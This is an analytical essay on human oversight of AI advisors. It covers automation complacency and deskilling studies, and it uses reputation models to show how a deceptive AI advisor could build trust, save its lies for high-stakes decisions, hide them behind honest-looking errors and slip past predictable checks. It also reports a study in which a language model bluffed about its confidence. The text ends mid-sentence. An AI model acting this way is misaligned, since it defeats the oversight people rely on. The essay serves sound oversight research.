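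*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which some participants worked alone on seven puzzles and others could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly arranged for the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed more than 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it had misled them.

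These figures support both the optimistic and the pessimistic view. If people used the chatbot the same way regardless of its accuracy, having it would raise their overall score as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 99% of the time, they would solve nearly 71% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. A person who surrenders to a good advisor does much better on average, but on the rare occasions when the advisor is wrong, she is less likely to get the right answer than if she had never asked.

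A second experiment limited half the participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, and people continued to rely heavily on the chatbot. A third offered half the participants 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, but still accepted more than half. Payment and feedback didn't make people cleverer, so the extra rejections, like Marcoccia's results, suggest that people accept a chatbot's answers to save effort. But because the same people received both payment and feedback, we can't tell whether they tried harder or learned that this chatbot made mistakes.

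People who enjoy hard thinking and people who are good at solving unfamiliar problems resisted the wrong answers more often, while people with more trust in AI gave in more. In the Anthropic trial, neither skill nor distrust of AI reliably protected people. This may be because the tasks differed. A careful person can discover that a puzzle answer is wrong, but analysts who carefully examined the agent's preferred method would have found it sound.

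*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, but they finished less. Expertise helped people notice when the agent's work was invalid, though twenty people are too few to say by how much. Checking could also put people at a disadvantage, because an employer who counted finished tasks would have ranked some of the experts below colleagues who had checked less.

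### Losing skill over months

None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to lose a skill. The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centers where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others.

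Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from under two points to more than ten. One might expect beginners to lose skill from lack of practice more readily than these 19 doctors, who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

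However, the study compared two periods, and more than the AI changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Consistent with this, doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found unaided in the earlier period. Unless the AI made them worse while it was running, something else must have lowered detection, such as the workload or a change in who came for an examination. A comparison with centers that had not introduced AI would have helped settle this, but the study had none.

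Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have become used to waiting for the marker and looked less carefully on days without it. That habit might disappear after a week of working unaided, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The difference matters to a ministry that wants its forecasters to take over when an AI system fails. They could do so within days if they had only stopped paying attention, but not if they had forgotten how to forecast. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from deciding which clinics a region needs, and nobody has measured whether officials get worse at that after years of AI advice.

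Concern about such losses is easier to find than measurements of them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about working with AI. Some worried they were losing the technical skills they needed to supervise it. They were in a good position to notice, but Anthropic recorded their impressions and did not test their skills. The Polish results fit the argument by Mitchell and colleagues that overseers lose skills they no longer practice, but are too ambiguous to establish it.

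### A longer record could help or harm

No study described here varied how long the advisor had been right. The analysts in the Anthropic trial worked with the agent for a single session. The people who answered film questions got advice from an AI whose name they never learned, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on some puzzles from the start. The Polish doctors used their system for up to three months, but the researchers did not compare short exposure with long, or a very accurate system with a mediocre one. The studies show that people can set aside their own judgment before an advisor has built up any record with them. They do not show whether a long run of good advice makes this worse.

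Long reliance on one AI advisor could plausibly weaken a decision maker's own judgment or make her better at questioning the advice. A minister who has agreed with the same system for ten years may have few opinions left that didn't come from it, but she has also had ten years to learn its habits. The agent in the Anthropic trial made the same five choices in nearly every run when left to itself, and an analyst who used it for an hour had no chance to see this. An analyst who had worked with it on fifty evaluations might have noticed that it always proposed weighting the farms in the same way, and begun to ask why.

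## Do overseers notice the rare failures of a reliable advisor?

A minister with excellent judgment can still approve a bad recommendation if she isn't looking for one. The fifth step of the pessimistic argument relies on the assumption that she won't look, because hundreds of good recommendations have given her no reason to. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption since the late 1980s, mainly with pilots and air traffic controllers in mind, who spend hours watching machines that almost always work.

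### Monitoring a machine while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, each person steered, managed fuel and watched gauges for faults, all at the same time, in four half-hour sessions. An automated routine dealt with most of the gauge faults, and the person had to catch the ones it missed. The routine was equally reliable throughout for some people, while for others it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

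People caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the reliability varied. So people neglected the gauges when they had other things to do and the routine was predictable enough to leave alone.

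Some of the people given a routine of constant reliability had one that was consistently poor, and even the better version missed about one fault in eight. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people stop watching a predictable machine than that they stop watching an excellent one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to the minister's situation by having the routine fail only once in a session. About half of the participants noticed the failure, and fewer did when it came late in the session than early. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the 1993 experiment and again found that people monitored a routine less well when its reliability was constant.

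Thackray and Touchstone found no such effect in 1989. Their participants watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for aircraft on a collision course. A computer aid pointed out the conflicts but failed once early in the session and once late. Participants with the aid were not reliably worse at spotting what it missed than those without it. But all the participants had only the radar to watch, so the result agrees with the second 1993 experiment, in which people with a single job caught nearly everything. A minister who reads recommendations between a budget meeting and a parliamentary debate is more like the people with three jobs.

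The safety researcher Sidney Dekker raised a more basic objection, that complacency is a folk concept, a familiar word that people mistake for an explanation. An investigator may conclude that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. This explanation also blames the crew and distracts from the design of the cockpit.

Defenders of the concept of complacency reply that researchers can measure how much people check without relying on whether they miss anything. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency in terms of where people direct their attention, which an experimenter can record. It found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Dekker's objection still applies to accident reports that infer complacency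 from the accident, and would also apply to an inquiry that called a minister complacent merely because she had approved a bad recommendation.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Deciding whether to accept an AI advisor's recommendation is a different task from watching gauges. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) studied this kind of decision and recorded how thoroughly people checked. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause, and the student could confirm or reject its diagnosis. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. They had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check.

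Half the students saw the aid fail once, at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of them followed it, compared with 20.4% of the students who had never seen it fail. The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Students who had seen it opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to test the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among those who hadn't.

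Reichenbach and colleagues expected long success to make people careless, because every check they skipped without harm would encourage them to skip more. They gave some students 5 correct diagnoses before the critical error and others 20. Among students who had never seen a failure, 6 of the 22 with the short run followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 22 with the long run. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but students kept opening about as many readings.

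This evidence suggests that the minister's vigilance depends more on whether she has ever seen the system fail than on how long it has been right. The two are hard to separate in a ministry, because a very reliable system may go years without an error that anyone sees. But if the effect holds there, one obviously wrong forecast in the first month could make her more vigilant than repeated warnings would.

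Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only six of them had skipped any of the readings that would have exposed it. The other five had opened all the readings they needed, though four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw, since they could not properly report it a moment later. If a ministry logged which files its officials opened before approving a recommendation, the log would not reveal this kind of failure.

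*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a newer experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast scans. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

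| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Since all of them saw the ten good suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much that good start contributed to their errors. The system was also wrong on 30% of the later scans, so these radiologists were deferring to a mediocre advisor. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate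 than they were without advice.

### Checks that miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without looking closely. One, who had initially examined the system's output carefully, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. One became more careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

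The researchers then asked 36 people to each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent fault, which the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

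Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a fault in place. Hardly anyone had approved the code without looking at it.

| What participants did about a silent fault | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
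| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults in different ways. One task was to write code that added up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own work, could easily miss this. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the total should have been zero. To check well, participants needed an idea of what might be wrong. Checking also took time, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

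A health official can make the same mistake with a vaccine forecast. If she reruns the AI system's calculation and gets the same number, she has checked its arithmetic but not whether it left out the children who turned six months old since the last census. She may still feel more confident than if she hadn't checked.

Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional users. If officials lose skill through disuse, experience with the system may not make up for the loss.

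Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent fault came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure. The result is also hard to reconcile with the spacecraft experiment, where one early failure still made a difference two hours later. Those students had trained for the task and knew which readings to check, so being suspicious was enough, whereas a programmer who suspects a fault still has to work out where to look.

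People also improved after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They checked no more often, but more of their checks addressed what the task required. Practice may account for part of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed, so a ministry would learn little about the quality of its oversight by asking officials how sure they are. Mitchell and colleagues favor measuring how people behave, which an auditor could do by planting errors.

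The agent's first attempt was faulty in four of six tasks, so this experiment provides little evidence about how people oversee an agent with a long record of reliability. It does show that people can miss most of an agent's silent faults even when the agent fails often and they are trying to check it.

### When a check is worth its cost

An operator can miss a failure without being careless. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if he checks less often than he should. Even one who checks as often as he should will miss some failures, because he can't look at everything all the time. On this view, researchers can't infer complacency from missed failures without first saying how often the operator should have checked.

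A simple sum gives an answer for advice. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose that a bad recommendation costs the ministry $10,000, that a check catches half of all errors, and that each check costs $100 in an official's time. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, each check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000, or $250 on average, and the ministry should check them all. If 1% are wrong, each check saves only $50 on average. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2%, and below that the ministry saves money by not checking.

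The best defense of the minister who stops checking is that the advisor's error rate has fallen from 5% to 1%, so an official who keeps reworking its forecasts is wasting public money. Several participants in the coding experiment reasoned similarly. One said the tasks felt unimportant and that higher stakes would have prompted more checking.

However, the chance of catching an error can depend on whether the system's reliability varies. If officials caught 82% of errors, as people did in the flight simulator when the routine's reliability varied, checking would be worthwhile at error rates above 1.2%. If they caught 33%, as people did when it was constant, checking would be worthwhile only above 3%. A predictable system can therefore make checks less worthwhile by making people worse at them. The effort of checking also matters, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports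 that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

The sum also leaves out what a check reveals about later recommendations. Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 recommendations a year and its system is wrong on 1% of them. The developer then updates the system, and the error rate rises to 10%, which means 90 more bad recommendations a year at a total cost of $900,000. A ministry that has stopped checking may not notice the change for a long time. If it had checked 50 random recommendations in the first year after the update, at a cost of $5,000, it would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one error. One error might not have alarmed anyone, but several would have. Each check still looks like a waste of money if it is judged only by the recommendation it covers.

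### An advisor that chooses where to be wrong

The most serious problem with the calculation is that it multiplies averages. This is fair if errors fall at random, so that a vaccine order worth a few thousand dollars is as likely to be wrong as the plan for a national hospital, but a misaligned advisor could choose which cases to get wrong.

Suppose two systems each give a ministry 1,000 recommendations a year, 10 of them bad. One makes its mistakes at random, and each mistake costs $10,000. Checking every recommendation would cost $100,000 and prevent only half the losses, or $50,000, so the ministry is right not to do it. The other system gives bad advice on the ten decisions where the damage is greatest, at $1 million each. Checking would still cost $100,000 but would prevent $5 million in losses. Both systems have an error rate of 1%, and a minister who had seen only routine errors so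 far would have no reason to treat them differently.

The minister could protect herself from the costliest errors by always checking decisions above a certain value. But an advisor that knew her rule could slant its advice on decisions just below that value, or spread one large aim over many small decisions. It could also mislead her in ways a check would probably miss, such as favoring one respectable method over another, as the agent did in the Anthropic trial. If a check has only a one in a thousand chance of catching a $1 million error, it saves at most $1,000 on average, even when the advice is certain to be bad. At an error rate of 1%, it saves $10 on average and costs $100, so she would save money by not checking, even though each error still loses $1 million.

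*Prey scan at random to evade observant predators* (2001) models a version of this problem in animals that look up from feeding to watch for predators. If predators attack at random times, an animal does best to look up at regular intervals. If predators watch the animal first, regular intervals make it more vulnerable because the predators can time their attacks. This would explain why real animals look up at irregular intervals. The same reasoning suggests that a ministry should make its checks hard to predict if its advisor might be choosing when to mislead it, even if a fixed schedule would catch more honest mistakes.

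### Formal and real authority

Economists have also explained how a rational person can keep the right to decide while losing control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their company's board, and the executives may in turn control the board.

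In their model, a principal has to choose among several projects whose value she doesn't know, and an agent studies them and recommends one. The principal can study them too, at a cost. With probability E, she finds out what they are worth and chooses her favorite, which brings her a payoff of B. Otherwise she has to rely on the agent, who has found out with probability e and recommends his own favorite. This is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. She approves it, because some of the projects would do her serious harm and she might pick one of those if she chose blindly. Her expected payoff is

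EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs her to become informed with probability E. Being informed brings her B, but without it she would still have received eαB on average by approving the agent's choice. Her gain from informing herself is therefore the difference, B(1 − eα). It shrinks as the agent becomes better informed (a higher e) and as she expects his interests to be closer to hers (a higher α).

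Suppose the health minister is the principal and the AI system is the agent, B is 100, the system is informed 90% of the time, and g(E) is 50E². If the minister thinks α is 0.5, she does best to inform herself on 55% of decisions, and the system's choice goes through on 41%. If she thinks α is 0.95, she does best to inform herself on 14.5%, and the system's choice goes through on 77%. She can overrule the system in both cases, but the higher she thinks α is, the less reason she has to gather the information that might lead her to do so.

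Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to the agent, such as an overloaded superior and urgent decisions. Both are typical of a minister's job. They also find that a superior who seldom intervenes has an advantage, because subordinates work harder on proposals that are likely to go through. This advantage probably disappears with an AI advisor, which can prepare a forecast just as thoroughly whether or not the minister will check it.

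If a minister's system really shares her aims, approving nearly everything is a good policy. In the example, her expected payoff is 87 when α is 0.95, compared with 60 when α is 0.5. But she acts on what she believes α to be. If she believes it is 0.95 and it is really 0.5, she will gather very little information, expect 87 and get 52. Even the 52 depends on the model's assumption that the advisor's favorite project is worth something to the minister on average. A misaligned advisor's favorite could be one of the projects that do her serious harm, and an uninformed minister would approve it for the same reason she approves everything else.

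## Does past good advice show how the advisor will act when more is at stake?

How much a good record should reassure the minister depends on what she was worried about. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her AI system is sound, meaning here that it is always right, and a 10% chance that it is incompetent and right only 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the chance that the system is sound after n correct answers at

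0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7ⁿ)

One correct answer raises the chance that the system is competent from 90% to about 93%, and ten raise it to 99.7%, because an incompetent system would rarely get ten right in a row.

Now suppose the other 10% is the chance of a deceiver, a misaligned advisor that imitates a sound one until a decision comes up that it cares about. A deceiver would also have given ten correct answers, so the 0.7 in the formula becomes 1 and the result is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, even after a thousand correct answers. If the minister instead gives incompetence and deception a 5% chance each, ten correct answers raise the chance that the system is sound to 94.6%, and further ones add almost nothing. The chance of a deceiver also rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, because the correct answers almost rule out incompetence and its lost probability is divided between the other two possibilities.

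A record of good advice is therefore better evidence of competence than of motive. The minister has to base her 10% estimate that the advisor is a deceiver on something else, such as what she knows about how the developer trained the system. Two officials who disagree about that figure can read the same ten years of good advice and still disagree. The record bears on motive only when the advisor tells the truth about something a deceiver might have lied about. If a deceiver would lie about a certain kind of decision half the time, one honest answer about such a decision raises the probability that the advisor is honest from 90% to 94.7%. So the minister needs to know when a deceiver would lie, a problem economists have worked on since the 1980s.

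### An enemy who behaves like a friend

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a decision maker who has to rely on an advisor whose motives she doesn't know. The advisor is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, the advisor knows the answer to a question and gives her a report, which may be false. She acts on the report or ignores it, and then learns whether it was true. Some rounds matter more than others. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy would like to lie every time, but a true report makes her more likely to believe a lie later.

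A stripped-down version of the game makes it possible to work out when the enemy will cash in. Suppose that on a decision worth x, the enemy gains x if the minister follows a false report and loses x if she follows a true one. If she ignores the report, it gains and loses nothing. She thinks the advisor is 90% likely to be a friend, so she follows its reports. After a single false one, she knows it is an enemy and never listens again. The enemy can therefore lie successfully only once, and if it does so in round T, its total gain is

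x(T) − [x(1) + x(2) + … + x(T − 1)]

The sum in brackets is what the enemy gave up by telling the truth in the earlier rounds. If all the decisions are equally important, the enemy lies in the first round, because it gives up more with each round it waits. With two decisions, it waits for the second only if that one is worth more than twice as much as the first. Suppose a hundred vaccine orders worth $10,000 each come before a decision about a national hospital. The enemy would give up $1 million by telling the truth about all the orders, and it could gain $10,000 by lying about the first, so it waits for the hospital decision only if that is worth more than $1.01 million.

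The minister can reasonably follow the advice on the hospital, because even if she knows exactly how an enemy would act, the report is still 90% likely to be true. But if a false report would do twenty times as much harm as a true one would do good, following the advice does more harm than good on average, even after a hundred correct vaccine orders. Unlike those orders, an honest report on the hospital would prove that the advisor was a friend, because an enemy would have lied.

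Sobel drew the partly optimistic conclusion that concern for reputation can hold long relationships together without binding contracts. The minister gets good advice while the enemy waits. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the idea to politics, where people often have to trust partners whose goals they can't observe. They wrote that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last "until someone cashes in". According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisors in later models also usually build trust first, then exploit and destroy it. Their own model concerns an enemy who hides what it knows. A spy with a secret source does nothing with the information for a while, so that the target thinks the spy is ignorant and acts more openly.

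Sobel's enemy loses something each time it gives good advice, because the advice helps someone it wants to harm. But a misaligned AI system might care about only a few matters, such as how the government regulates AI, and lose nothing by forecasting vaccine demand correctly. The sum in brackets would then be zero, and the system would do best to save its lie for the decision it cares about most, however long it had to wait.

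A system that gave good advice while waiting to exploit a more important decision would risk being replaced before that decision came. If the ministry has an even chance of switching to a different system each year, the current one has a one-in-eight chance of still being in use after three years. A decision three years away would therefore have to be worth at least eight times as much to the system as one today to justify the wait. Developers often replace their models, so a deceptive system that waits might never get to act. Replacement protects the minister less if the next model has the same aims.

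Greater trust can also make a strategic advisor less honest. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, give the example of a health agency that warns the public when the risk of infection is high. People want to take precautions only when the risk is high, but a strategic agency wants them to take precautions all the time. The public can't tell whether the agency is strategic or follows a fixed, mostly honest rule. The agency's reputation is the probability people assign to its following the rule. In the equilibrium that is best for the strategic agency, when its reputation is very high, it issues a warning whether or not there is a danger, and people believe the warning. In their computations, with rare exceptions, a better reputation made a strategic agency less likely to tell the truth.

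People who believe these warnings act sensibly. Suppose the risk is high 30% of the time, the agency is 90% likely to be honest, and an honest agency never gives a false alarm. Even if a strategic agency always warns, 81% of warnings will be true on average. The strategic agency can exploit its reputation because the public has good reason to trust agencies that seem just like it.

### Honest mistakes as cover

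In Sobel's model, a friend is never wrong, so an enemy's first lie exposes him. Real advisors make mistakes, and *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to allow for honest mistakes. Its advisors are company insiders and market gurus who have incomplete information about an asset and can profit by misleading other investors. When a guru's tip turns out to be wrong, investors can't be sure whether he lied or was mistaken, so he can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding him out.

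A manipulative advisor is harder to detect when honest advisors also make mistakes. Suppose an honest advisor is wrong 10% of the time, while a manipulator with equally good information deliberately reverses one report in five. The manipulator is then wrong 26% of the time. If the minister begins 90% sure that the advisor is honest, one wrong report lowers that confidence to 78%, whereas in Sobel's game it would fall to zero. Five correct reports then bring it back to 90%. If a manipulator kept lying at the same rate, it would typically take about 42 reports, eight of them lies, for the minister to become 90% sure it was dishonest. A manipulator that lied less whenever its reputation had suffered could avoid detection for longer.

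As AI systems become more accurate, deception should become harder to pass off as honest error, as long as the minister finds out when a report is wrong. If an honest system is wrong only 1% of the time, a manipulator that reverses one report in five is about 21 times as likely to give a wrong report. A single error would then cut the minister's confidence that the system is honest from 90% to about 30%.

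Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested this condition in a laboratory game in which experts made announcements to investors. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, but others remained deniable. When experts had a reputation to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Without reputations, competition between experts led to more of the risky lies and never protected the investors. The experts were human, but a misaligned AI system would have the same incentive. It could keep a perfect record on vaccine orders while slanting its advice on clinics, if nobody could evaluate that advice afterwards.

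An advisor may influence whether anyone can check its advice. For example, if the AI system advises against a trial of mobile clinics and the minister agrees, the ministry will have no trial results that could prove the advice wrong. Camara models an expert whose prediction affects how much the public later learns about what was true. In this model, a better initial reputation can make the expert less credible.

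### When a good advisor shades the truth

Sobel assumes that a friendly advisor tells the truth, as do Benabou and Laroque. Morris (2001) dropped that assumption in *Political Correctness* and found that an advisor with exactly the decision maker's aims may have a reason to lie. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker may think she is racist and discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend affirmative action to protect her influence, even though she cares only about good policy.

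In the model, a decision maker faces one decision in each of two rounds. Before each decision, the advisor gets information that is usually but not always right. A good advisor wants the best decision, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction. Suppose the minister thinks her AI system may be biased towards closing clinics. In the second round, the advisor no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so a good advisor reports honestly and a bad one recommends closure regardless of its information. The more confident the minister is that the advisor is good, the more weight she therefore gives to a recommendation to close. This makes a good reputation valuable in the first round, even to an advisor that only wants to be useful.

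Suppose the advisor's information is right 80% of the time, the minister is 90% sure that the advisor is good, and both good and bad advisors behave in the first round as they would in the last. A bad advisor would never recommend keeping a clinic open, so if the advisor does, she knows it is good. If it recommends closure and turns out to be wrong, her confidence falls to 64%. If it turns out to be right, her confidence still falls, to 88%, because a bad advisor would also have recommended closure. Morris proved that whenever the advice conveys any information, making the recommendation a bad advisor favors lowers the advisor's reputation, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

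A good advisor that has learned that a clinic should close must weigh getting this decision right against keeping its influence over later ones. If it cares enough about the later ones, the minister can learn nothing from the first round of advice. She knows that a good advisor would avoid recommending closure even when the clinic should close, so a recommendation to keep it open doesn't inform her either.

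In the model, concern for reputation also makes bad advisors moderate their bias and gives the decision maker a chance to learn whether her advisor is good or bad. Morris shows that either benefit may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the circumstances.

The same problem could arise with an AI system that has no ambition to keep its influence. A developer that rewards a system for seeming impartial may train it to avoid any recommendation that looks slanted, even a well-founded one. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether to hand more of its forecasting to AI. "Yes" might be the right answer, but a system seeking influence would also say yes. A system trained to avoid suspicion could therefore say no even when "yes" is right. The ministry would lose useful advice while becoming more confident that the system had no agenda.

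### Raising the stakes slowly

A cautious minister could start the system on minor decisions and give it larger ones as it proves itself. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that starting small can be the best arrangement when two parties may have very different aims. In its model, it is the decision maker who may have a hidden bias, and the advisor must decide how much to tell her. For example, an investor may hide her real preferences from her financial advisor. If she acts on a hidden bias, the advisor stops giving her useful information, so she has a reason to behave well while larger decisions lie ahead. When the possible conflict is large enough and her initial reputation bad enough, the stakes rise over time in the best equilibrium for both parties. With a larger conflict, the stakes start smaller and grow faster.

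Atakan and colleagues find that the stakes have to grow at just the rate that leaves a biased party indifferent between behaving well and acting on the bias. The stripped-down version of Sobel's game, in which the advisor has the hidden aims, has a similar tipping point. When each decision is worth exactly twice the previous one, an enemy gains the same amount whenever it lies. If each is worth 1.5 times the previous one, the enemy does best to lie at once, so the minister finds out while little is at stake. If each is worth three times the previous one, the enemy does best to wait for the last and largest decision. A minister who wants to expose an enemy early should therefore raise the stakes by less than a factor of two each time.

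Slow promotion works in this example because the enemy loses something by telling the truth. A deceptive AI system that loses nothing by giving good routine advice would pass every stage and lie only when the most was at stake. Starting with small decisions would still limit the damage from incompetence, but it would only delay the damage from deception. Ministers also don't control the order in which decisions arrive. A system that has handled flu orders for three years may face a pandemic in the fourth, and move from small decisions to enormous ones within a week.

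### An agent that reports its own confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who must decide whether to do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it. Doing it herself takes more effort but always works. Suppose she values success at 100 and her own effort at 60, and the agent charges 20. She should delegate only if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success. The agent knows whether its chance is high or low and reports one or the other. An honest agent reports truthfully, but a strategic agent aims to earn fees, which it receives even when it fails.

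The user doesn't know at first whether the agent is honest or how able it is. She learns about its performance only from tasks she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail could protect its record by admitting low confidence and letting her do the task herself. Under some conditions, an agent could even gain by claiming low confidence when it expects to succeed. Arghal and colleagues prove that agents underreport their confidence this way only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

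Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium in this game. If it were, the user would believe every confident report and blame every failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then bluff by claiming high confidence on a task it expected to fail, and collect the fee without harming its reputation. If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, no matter how much it cares about the future. If one failure could destroy the user's trust, an agent that cares enough about the future bluffs only some of the time, but it bluffs more often when the user trusts it more. Mathevet and colleagues found much the same for the health agency in their model.

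Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that any misreporting would come from the incentives rather than from misjudging its own ability. They varied how much the user trusted the agent and how much the agent should care about future fees, across 100 situations. The model bluffed, claiming high confidence, on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. In the situations where a perfectly strategic agent would always bluff, it did so 72% of the time. It seems to have held back because it misjudged the user. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure, so a model that understood users better might bluff more.

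The researchers also used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its chance of being right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but 74% of the time inside it. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers also halved inside the game, so its reported confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

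Overall, the researchers calculated that a user who took the bluffing model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. She could recover less than a third of that loss by learning exactly how the model misreports, because the reports no longer contain most of the information she needs. More capable agents do less damage, but she would lose 36% of the possible gains even if every agent were able. Too much suspicion can also reduce her gains. When most agents were able, a trusting user did better than a sophisticated one with wrong beliefs about them.

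The user in these experiments was a formula, and the researchers gave the model the role of an agent that earns fees when it is chosen. The results therefore show how a model can respond to that incentive, but they do not establish that the AI systems ministries use have a similar one. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human approval can create such an incentive unintentionally.

### A machine that learned to build trust

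The strategy Sobel describes, building trust and then exploiting it, can arise without a deliberate plan. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), an AI system learned it by trial and error while playing a ten-round trust game against people. In each round, a person, the investor, received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the AI system. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the system returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum.

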